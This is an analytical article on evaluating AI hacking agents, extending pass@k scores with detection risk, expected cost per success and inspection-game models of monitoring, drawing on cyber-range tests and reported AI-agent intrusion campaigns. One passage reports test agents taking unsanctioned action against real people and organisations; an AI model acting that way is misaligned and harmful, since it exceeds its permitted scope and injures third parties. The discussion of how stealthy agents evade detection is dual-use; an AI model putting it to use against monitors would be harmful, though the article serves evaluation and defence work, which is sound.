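# Adding detection risk to evaluations of AI hacking agents with inspection games

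## What repeated-attempt hacking tests measure and leave out

An AI hacking agent is a language model that operates security software by itself to break into a computer system. Governments and AI companies test these agents to learn how much damage an attacker could do with them. The usual test runs the agent several times against a target and counts the target as solved if any run succeeds, as though the failed runs had no consequences for the attacker. If people are monitoring the network, a failed run can reveal the attacker and end the whole intrusion. To account for this, a test has to measure how often defenders would catch the agent. Inspection games offer a way to reason about the result. They are game-theory models in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may break a rule and hopes to escape notice.

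The agent works in a loop in which the model writes out what it intends to do, issues a command, reads the result and starts again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent in one well-known test, The Last Ones, as a standard loop of this kind (called ReAct, for reasoning and acting) with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. Everything ran on virtual machines, and a run could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An attempt is one such run, from the start until the agent succeeds, is detected or gives up. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker against one target. Real attackers run campaigns, so an evaluator who has results for single attempts needs a rule for combining them.

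### Flags and ranges

The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, which comes from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the agent must find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, keeps a suite of 96 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst with no security training to tasks suited to a professional with ten years' experience. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, agents had five attempts at each of 70 tasks.

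Few challenges in this format are still hard for agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to a set of CTFs in which people working with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every one in under an hour, and computing for the whole set cost less than $20. They concluded that useful tests will probably need active defenders. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults that led the institute away from public CTFs.

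AISI moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines and services, with weaknesses that an attacker has to chain together. Unlike a CTF, which tests one skill at a time, a range also tests whether the agent can plan over many hours and recover when a step goes wrong. Ghanem's February 2025 talk described defensive tooling as part of the design, but in July 2026 AISI wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts.

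### Alert, detection and response

An alert is a signal from a monitoring tool that something may be wrong, but it doesn't lead to detection or response unless someone reads it. Detection happens when the defender recognises an intrusion as real, and response is what the defender does next, such as isolating a machine or resetting credentials.

On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's own research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The transfers were a sign that something might be wrong, but it took an investigation to establish that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

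Sometimes defenders never start an investigation. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported on a red team, a group that attacks an organisation to test its security. The organisation had mature defences but did not detect the team at any stage, even when the team tried to provoke a response. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the chance of detection from a list of security products, and in some real networks a failed attempt may have little consequence for the attacker.

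### The pass@k measure

The usual rule for combining attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An evaluator does not know p and has to estimate it from n runs, of which c succeeded. The obvious course is to put c/n in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives too low an answer on average. The curve of pass@k against p bends downwards, so overestimates of p add less to the result than underestimates take away. They use a different estimator:

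pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible k-run selections that contain only failures. Its expected value is exactly (1 − p)^k, so the estimator is unbiased.

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs and 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Putting 0.3 into the simple formula gives 0.83. At k = 8 the estimator returns exactly 1, because only seven runs failed and any eight must include a success. This doesn't prove that the agent would always succeed within eight attempts, because the estimator is unbiased but noisy with only ten runs. With more runs, the two formulas give closer results. For 50 successes in 200 runs, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the simple formula gives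 a pass@10 of 0.94 and the estimator gives 0.95.

The pass@k measure came from code generation. Chen and colleagues adopted it from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues to score Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. Codex wrote many candidate programs for each of 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any candidate passed the few automatic checks for that problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A wrong program fails its checks inside an isolated environment and harms nobody, so a programmer who has the checks can discard 99 bad drafts and keep the good one. For that use, pass@k fairly describes how useful the model is.

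### Four assumptions

Applying the measure to a hacking campaign requires assuming that attempts are independent, the target resets between them, the attacker can tell which attempt worked, and failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

The attempts in a campaign are probably not independent, because they share a target. If the network has no weakness the agent can find, the hundredth attempt will fail like the first. Suppose an agent always beats half of the networks in a test and never beats the other half. Pooling all the runs gives p = 0.5 and a pass@5 of 0.97, but the agent will never beat more than half of them, however often it tries. Reports that pool runs from different targets make this error. Chen and colleagues avoid it by computing pass@k for each problem separately and then averaging the results.

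In a simulation, the evaluator can easily reset every machine before the next run. On a real network, earlier changes persist, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier on the same system. A defender can benefit too, for example by changing the passwords between attempts. Pass@k can therefore overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success, and without data on what attempts leave behind, it is unclear which error is larger.

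Pass@k assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which matters a lot in programming. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an "oracle" that knows the checks in advance and picks the best of k samples. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when one of 100 samples was chosen using the checks, and 44.5% when it was chosen using the model's own confidence. For hacking, this is probably the mildest of the assumptions, because an intruder who has obtained an administrator's password can try it. The assumption is less safe when the goal is vague, such as stealing whichever documents turn out to be valuable.

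Hacking differs from programming mainly in that a failed attempt can alert a defender. In a test without defenders, failure uses only computing time, which is inexpensive. By AISI's figures of July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. At such prices an attacker can make k very large. An agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a pass@100 of 0.39, but only if the defender misses as many as 99 failures. A defender who catches the third attempt and shuts the intruder out prevents the other 97, and the formula doesn't account for this.

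### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to network takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

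These are the numbers from the worked example above, so Mythos Preview's pass@5 on this range is 0.92. Whether that score is meaningful for a defended network depends on the seven failed attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts, and three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. They typically got more than halfway through the attack before stalling, and in a monitored network each would have left a lot of evidence for defenders to find. AISI stated that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts, and that it therefore could not say whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems.

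That result was out of date within about a month, when a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range to date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, so the agent had to find a route that the designers did not know about. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the range has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and reserves a special workstation for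 administrators. The agent started with network access but no login credentials for those domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 of 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the figures don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

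With 12 successes in 12 runs, the estimate of pass@k is 1 for every k, including k = 1, so retries did not inflate the score. Twelve runs is still a small sample, and an agent with a true success rate of 0.78 would succeed in all of them about one time in twenty. The agent can also make mistakes within a run without penalty. Zorz quotes the technical report as saying that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that works this way will sometimes guess wrong, and on a live network each wrong guess could trigger an alert.

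Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or flags suspicious behaviour. It had no security operations centre, the team that reads the alerts, and no human or AI that could respond to them. Some other tests record whether a defender notices the agent, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this one doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection. A defender would have had 15.4 hours to notice the median run, and it is unknown how many of the twelve runs a defender would have stopped.

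A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no credentials, but the institute treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. The runs skipped the break-in from outside, one of the stages at which a defender might have caught the agent, which makes them less useful for estimating detection risk. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and from an existing foothold separately.

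## Putting a price on a failed attempt

An evaluator who wants to penalize failed attempts first has to decide which attacker the test represents. A criminal who tries a thousand online shops loses almost nothing when one of them blocks the agent, but a spy who needs documents from one particular ministry may lose the whole operation if the ministry blocks it. The same test results can therefore imply a serious risk from one attacker and a small risk from the other.

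### Expected cost per success

For the criminal, a failure costs little more than the computing. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, proposed a measure for this case in *When Success Rates Mislead*. The measure, expected cost per success, is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, this comes to c/p.

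A leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs on one of Irregular's challenges, involving a misused cryptographic scheme. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $224. On another challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a publicly known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals can afford $224, and Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task like the first as practically solved despite the low success rate.

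The $224 is an average, and the actual cost varies a lot. At a success rate of 1.7%, half of all attackers would succeed within 41 runs, for about $156, while one in ten would still not have succeeded after 134 runs and $510 of spending. The estimates may also be rough. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of 4.16%, and if Irregular's figure comes from that, a second success in those runs would have halved the $965.

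Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator cuts a run off. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that it falls at first as the budget per run grows, then rises because the extra steps mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The study recommends calculating it at several budgets. On a monitored network, a longer run would also give defenders more time to notice it, so an attacker's best budget is probably smaller than laboratory tests would suggest.

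Costs on easier tasks are now very low. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 CTF challenges in isolated environments, and most models cost between $1.03 and $3.78 per solved challenge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 and made about 21 tool calls per challenge, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost slightly more, at $1.45, but made about 145 calls. Some of those calls only process files on the agent's own machine, but on a live network the busier agent would probably give defenders more to notice, which cost per success doesn't measure.

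### Wide-net and targeted attackers

Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who try many targets. They can choose which targets to attack, and they can retry, because a failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged. They face few consequences for failure, since it is hard to establish who was responsible. Defenders have to find the real threats among failed attempts and harmless traffic, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack.

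A hacking spree in the autumn of 2026 fits this description well. Colliander's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of a lone Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to enter more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops, and broke into those of more than 100 companies. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the total cost at about $5,000, or roughly $4 for each site tried and $50 for each success. The agents failed to break into about eleven sites in twelve, and the hacker moved on from those.

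Google's analysts found similarly noisy behavior in what they believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The tools gave up stealth for speed and left traces even when they succeeded (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

Irregular's analysis excludes skilled attackers, often working for a state, who target one specific live system. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, prompt them to strengthen the system, close that route permanently or cause a political incident. Whether the attacker is very likely to succeed in a few attempts may matter more than cost. Irregular says that such cases need a different analysis, but doesn't supply one.

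*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks by the effort they take. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked, while a targeted attack takes effort for each victim and so is profitable only against unusually valuable ones. AI agents weaken this distinction because they can do the work for each victim for a few dollars. The consequences of failure are now a better guide to which kind of attacker a test should represent.

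### Targets that reset and targets that keep state

Those consequences depend partly on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets by whether the attacker can start again from the same point. A non-stateful target can return to its initial condition or exists in many identical copies, like a program file that the attacker has copied and can study offline. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords.

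Repeated sampling, which means running the agent again until it succeeds, works well on targets that reset between runs. On targets that keep state, each run changes the conditions for the next. Wei and colleagues therefore score agents by pass@k on targets that reset and by pass@1 on those that keep state, where they assume the attacker has only one chance.

An attacker can spend a computing budget on more attempts if the target resets, but otherwise has to spend it beforehand, improving the agent on practice tasks. Within a budget of eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, worth less than $36, Wei and colleagues raised an agent's score on a set of beginners' CTF tasks by more than 40% from a baseline of 0.58. The gains were largest where the agent could retry, but preparation also helped when it had only one chance, so a single run of an unprepared agent can understate the risk even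 in that setting.

Allowing only one attempt at every stateful target seems too strict. The login page locks an account only after several failures, and a locked account may not prompt an investigation. The evaluator needs the probability that an attempt ends the campaign, which can range from zero (unlimited retries) to one (a single attempt).

### The stopping model

Suppose that every attempt ends in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability p, it leads to detection that stops the campaign with probability d, or it fails quietly with probability 1 − p − d. Only a quiet failure allows another attempt. To succeed on attempt number j, the agent must first fail quietly j − 1 times, so the probability of succeeding on exactly that attempt is p(1 − p − d)^(j − 1). Adding these probabilities for the first k attempts gives a geometric series, whose sum is

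detection-adjusted pass@k = p[1 − (1 − p − d)^k] / (p + d)

If d is zero, the result is the ordinary pass@k. If every failure leads to detection, then d = 1 − p and the result is p for any k, as under Wei and colleagues' one-chance rule.

As k grows, the term in square brackets approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches p/(p + d), the share of campaigns that end in success before they end in detection. By contrast, ordinary pass@k approaches 1, which implies that an attacker with unlimited attempts always succeeds eventually. An agent with p = 0.01 and d = 0.01 has the same ceiling, 0.50, as one with p = 0.30 and d = 0.30, but the first agent takes longer to reach it because a campaign lasts 1/(p + d) attempts on average.

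### Two agents compared

This example uses two invented agents. Agent A succeeds often but is conspicuous, with p = 0.30 and d = 0.30. Agent B succeeds less often but rarely causes a detection, with p = 0.10 and d = 0.02.

| Attempts allowed (k) | A, pass@k | B, pass@k | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
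| 8 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Ordinary pass@k ranks A above B for any finite number of attempts. With the adjustment, B leads from the eighth attempt onward. A's campaigns last fewer than two attempts on average, compared with more than eight for B's, so allowing more attempts adds almost nothing to A's score.

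Which agent is more dangerous depends on the attacker. Someone with time for only three attempts at one target would do better with A. That limit can be realistic, since the median run on Zero Energy takes 15.4 hours and eight runs of that length would take about five days. An attacker with many possible targets would also prefer A, because the agent can move to another target after a detection, and A succeeds three times as often per attempt. B is better for an attacker who needs one particular network and has time to wait. An evaluator who publishes a single adjusted score must therefore state the number of attempts, k, used to calculate it and explain why an attacker would have that many.

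### When an attack is worth making

An attacker who can succeed may still decide that the risk is too great. Let V be the attacker's gain from success, L the loss from detection and c the cost of an attempt. One attempt is worth pV − dL − c on average. With probability 1 − p − d it fails quietly and the attacker is back at the start, so the value W of the whole campaign satisfies

W = pV − dL − c + (1 − p − d)W

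and solving for W gives

W = (pV − dL − c) / (p + d)

Attacking is worthwhile only if pV exceeds dL + c. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the value of attacking but doesn't change its sign, so in this model repeated attempts aren't worthwhile if a single attempt isn't.

Suppose success is worth $100,000, detection costs the attacker $150,000, and an attempt costs $168, the median cost of a Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra. On average, a campaign with agent A then loses about $25,000, and one with agent B gains about $57,000. The computing cost hardly affects either result.

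Dividing the condition by p gives V > (c + dL)/p. If detection costs the attacker nothing, the right-hand side is c/p, which is Irregular's expected cost per success. The extra term, dL/p, is the attacker's expected loss from detection per success. For Irregular's first challenge, the break-even value is $224 if L is zero. It would be about $29,600 if each run had a 5% chance of being detected and detection cost the attacker $10,000.

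Evaluators will rarely know V or L, and a government's loss from a spying scandal may have no sensible dollar value. But evaluators can still report d/p, the number of detections per success. When computing is cheap, attacking is worthwhile if V/L exceeds d/p, which is 1 for agent A and 0.2 for agent B.

The model also implies that an attacker who starts should continue after every quiet failure, because the odds never change. Real attempts do not all have the same odds. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on what an intruder does after gaining a foothold, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 31.7% of single attempts and solved 43.9% of tasks in at least one of three. If every attempt had had an independent 31.7% chance of success, it would have solved about 68% of tasks. Many of the tasks were probably beyond the agent, and retrying them would only have increased its risk of detection. The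 agents left warnings in the logs and repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are decoy services that legitimate users have no reason to contact.

A quiet failure thus gives the attacker reason to think the target is a hard one. Suppose half of all targets give A its usual odds and the other half have no weakness it can find, with d = 0.30 for both. The chance of success is 0.15 on the first attempt, 0.11 after one quiet failure and 0.07 after two. If V is four times L and computing is free, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 0.075, so a rational attacker gives up after the second failure, even though neither failure was detected.

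### Detection after success

The stopping model ends at success, but an attacker who has gained control of a network may not have gained anything of value yet. Suppose in a share s of successes the defender evicts the attacker before the attacker can benefit. The probability of a useful success then falls from p to p(1 − s), and the probability of a stop rises from d to d + ps. Their sum stays the same, so the adjusted score is multiplied by 1 − s, whatever the value of k.

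If s is 0.4 for both agents, A's ceiling falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and B's from 0.83 to 0.50. B still takes the lead at the eighth attempt. But a conspicuous agent will probably have a larger s. If s is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, B leads from the fourth attempt.

The size of s depends on the attacker's goal. A thief may copy a customer database in minutes, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year can lose most of the value if detected in the second month. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) also allows for a thief who gets away with the loot and is convicted later. It treats success and conviction as independent and subtracts the expected punishment from the expected takings. An evaluator can do the same by subtracting the expected punishment from V. Zero Energy's endpoint was administrative control, which leaves s unmeasured.

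### Detection without eviction

Only detections that stop the campaign count towards d. If defenders recognise 30% of A's attempts as intrusions but remove the attacker in only a third of those cases, d is 0.10 and A's ceiling is 0.75. An evaluator who set d to 0.30 would get a ceiling of 0.50 and overestimate the defence.

Sometimes the person who notices an intrusion cannot remove the intruder. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, describes more than 20 control panels for an AI hacking system that were open to anyone on the internet. Through them, researchers could see how the probable criminals chose targets and directed their agents. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a researcher watched for a couple of weeks as the hacker behind the spree broke into one company's website after another. An outsider's knowledge of an intrusion does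 not change d until the victim acts on it.

An attacker may also return after an eviction. If each return is a new campaign with the same odds, the probability of at least one success in m campaigns of unlimited length is 1 − [d/(p + d)]^m. Agent A reaches 0.75 with two campaigns and 0.88 with three, which is more than B achieves in one.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a network with several layers of defence. Layers stay broken once the attacker breaks them, but if the defender detects an attempt, it can repair them all, and a returning attacker has to start again. In Lohn's example, the network has 15 layers, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn calculates that 100,000 attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of even one breach.

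That figure is much too low. The calculation assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts, but the attackers who get through undetected are mostly those who happen to need far fewer. In the stopping model, p and d are both 0.05 at each layer, so an attacker has a one in two chance of passing each layer and a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 95%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because small improvements in detection offset large increases in the number of attackers. Doubling d to 0.10 brings the chance of a breach below 1%.

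### Tools exposed at one target

A detection can also cost the attacker something at other targets. Schechter and Smith model a thief who uses one secret software flaw against victim after victim until somebody discovers it and the manufacturer repairs it. The value of the flaw to the thief is

(probability of success × loot − probability of conviction × fine) / probability of exposure per theft

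The derivation is the same as for W, except that a success doesn't end the series, so only exposure appears in the denominator. Doubling the probability of exposure halves what the thief can expect to take. At 2% per theft, the flaw lasts for 50 victims on average, and at 4% for 25. Schechter and Smith conclude that organisations that share information about attacks are less attractive targets. Such sharing also makes Irregular's condition that failures have little consequence less likely to hold, since a wide-net attacker who fails at one company may lose access to the next.

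An attacker with a valuable tool may therefore hold it back. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, define a tool's stealth as the probability that it remains usable after being used. In their example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and an unused tool has an 80% chance of surviving the year. The best policy is to wait for a roll of at least three if the tool's stealth is 0.1, but to use it whatever the roll if its stealth is 0.8. Criminals, whose stakes hardly vary, do best to use a tool immediately and for as long as it works. The stopping model has a fixed V and leaves out this choice of when to attack.

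In the stopping model, L should include the attacker's loss when a tool is exposed, and AI may be reducing that loss. Otto describes a system in the Google case that compares widely used software before and after each security update, works out what the update repaired, then writes an attack and runs it on machines that haven't installed the update. Google also counted 22 exploited flaws unknown to vendors in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, though the count doesn't show how many AI found. If an agent can replace an exposed tool within hours, a targeted attacker has less reason to hold back, and an evaluator who bases L on past espionage cases may set it too high.

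## Modelling monitoring as an inspection game

The stopping model treats d as a fixed property of the target, but the defender partly chooses it. A security team chooses how many of its alerts to read, and usually reads more when it expects more attacks. Attackers prefer targets where they expect nobody to be looking. Each side's best choice therefore depends on the other's, and solving an inspection game gives both.

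### From arms control to auditing

Governments paid for early inspection games to help police arms treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of the work to 1961–1968, when the problem was how to inspect a nuclear test ban. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors had to check countries' accounts of their nuclear material. Every measurement has some error, so the models had to include statistics as well as strategy.

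*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes how the same mathematics later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental protection. In all of these areas, the inspected party can manipulate the evidence.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude quality control from inspection games because faulty parts don't try to hide. They also exclude a destroyer's search for a submarine because the submarine isn't breaking a rule by hiding. In an inspection game, the inspector would rather prevent a violation than catch one. Network defenders have the same preference, since even an intrusion they catch early costs them money. Unlike treaty inspectors, though, they usually don't know who the other party is, so V and L have to describe a type of attacker.

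### One attack and one decision to monitor

The game covers a single period, such as a week, in which a potential attacker either attacks or doesn't, and the defender either monitors or doesn't. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Monitoring here means the work that takes people's time, such as reading alerts and investigating the suspicious ones. It costs the defender M and detects an attack with probability D. Without it, the defender detects nothing. As before, the attacker gains V from success and loses L from detection. For simplicity, we assume that every undetected attack succeeds.

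Suppose V = 100, L = 300, M = 2 and D = 0.8. An undetected attack does 60 units of harm to the defender and a detected one does 10, so detection prevents H = 50 units of harm. If the attacker attacks while the defender monitors, the attacker's average payoff is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 300 = −220. The defender loses 2 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 22 on average.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | attacker −220, defender −22 | attacker 0, defender −2 |
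| Don't monitor | attacker 100, defender −60 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

In every cell of this table, one side would do better by switching its action. If the defender isn't monitoring, the attacker should attack. The defender should then monitor, to lose 22 instead of 60. Once monitored, the attacker should stay away, but then the defender loses 2 by monitoring and should stop, which makes attacking worthwhile again. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. This game has none in pure strategies, where each side always takes the same action.

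*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the same circle on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A single inspector for the whole system would collect plenty of fines, because many passengers would travel without paying, but inspectors who checked everybody would collect none, because all passengers would buy tickets.

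### The mixed equilibrium

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. Let the defender monitor with probability m. An attack then has a probability mD of being detected, and detection both deprives the attacker of V and costs L. An attack is therefore worth V − mD(V + L) on average. The attacker is indifferent when this is zero, so

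m = V / [D(V + L)]

Let the attacker attack with probability a. Monitoring then averts harm of aDH on average and costs M. The defender is indifferent when the two are equal, so

a = M / (DH)

In the example, m is 100/(0.8 × 400), or 0.31, and a is 2/(0.8 × 50), or 0.05. These values can describe proportions, so neither side has to make each choice at random. The defender might examine 31% of the weeks' logs, in an order outsiders can't predict, and 5% of potential attackers might attack in any given week.

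The next table varies D and keeps everything else the same.

| D | Monitoring rate (m) | Attack rate (a) | Share of attacks detected (mD) | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 52 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

If a new agent is half as likely to be detected, D falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the attack rate and the defender's loss both double. The defender also monitors twice as much, so it still detects a quarter of the attacks. In equilibrium that share is V/(V + L), whatever the value of D. The share of intrusions that defenders catch could therefore stay the same even if attackers' tools improved a great deal.

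A test in which analysts watch the network all the time measures D, but an attacker in the field faces d = mD, which is 0.25 in the example even when D is 0.8. Unless real defenders also watch all the time, an evaluator who puts the test result directly into the stopping model would overstate the attacker's risk, by a factor of about three in this example.

Below D = 0.25, even constant monitoring doesn't deter the attacker. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for treaty inspections, where the inspected state complies only if the chance of detection exceeds V/(V + L). When D falls below 0.25, the defender's loss jumps from just under 10 to about 50, because the attacker goes from attacking in about one week in six to attacking every week. Monitoring still limits the damage enough to be worth its cost until D falls below M/H, or 0.04.

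The threshold depends heavily on what the attacker has to lose. If L were 10 instead of 300, D would have to exceed 0.91 to deter anyone. A criminal who attacks over a thousand online shops from abroad probably has similarly little to lose. Such an attacker always attacks, the defender always monitors, and d equals D, so the stopping model doesn't need the game. The game matters most for targeted attackers, who lose a lot if they are caught. V can also be lower for an attacker with other targets, because only the gain over the next-best target counts. Monitoring may then move the attack to someone else's network without preventing it.

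### Harsher penalties and the attack rate

The formula for the attack rate a doesn't include the penalty L or the attacker's gain V. If the penalty triples to 900, the defender monitors 12.5% of the time instead of 31%, and the attack rate stays at 5%.

*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) made this result well known. Economists following Gary Becker had treated the chance of being caught as fixed, so a harsher penalty made crime less attractive. Tsebelis treated the police as players too. When the penalty rises, people commit fewer crimes at first, so the police catch fewer offenders and cut back on patrols. Crime then becomes attractive again and rises until patrols are just worth their cost, which happens at the original crime rate.

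The attack rate depends instead on the defender's payoffs. If a cheaper tool halves M, the attack rate halves too, and monitoring stays at 31%. Some improvements can increase the defender's expected loss. Suppose better backups reduce the loss from an undetected attack from 60 to 35. H falls to 25, which makes monitoring less worthwhile, and the attack rate doubles to 10%. The defender's expected loss then rises from 3 to 3.5.

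A real company is unlikely to be worse off with backups, and critics have found that the penalty result holds only under certain conditions. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once, it holds only if they choose among separate options, such as monitoring or not, and if the change in payoffs is small enough. The example shows why the size of the change matters. At D = 0.2 and L = 300, the attacker always attacks. Raising L to 500 lowers the threshold to 0.17, so deterrence starts to work and the attack rate falls from 100% to 20%.

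The result also holds only if the inspector doesn't benefit from the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection in Munich, the transport association keeps the fines. The equilibrium share of passengers without a ticket is the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare dodging. A company rarely gets any money from a hacker who goes to prison, so Tsebelis's version is probably closer to network defence. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

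### Laboratory experiments

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the penalty result with 196 people playing for money. Some players could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to check on them. A theft earned the thief 5 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty was 6 points for half the 30 rounds and 25 for the other half, and a second experiment reversed the order. The observed figures below cover the middle half of the rounds in both experiments.

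| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

Inspectors cut back when the penalty rose, but by much less than the theory predicts. Thieves also responded to the penalty, though in theory it should not have changed their behaviour. Both groups seem to have paid more attention to their own payoffs, and less to their opponents', than players in equilibrium would.

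*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deter people in an inspection game. Standard theory predicts this in their version of the game, so the result doesn't count against the theory in the same way.

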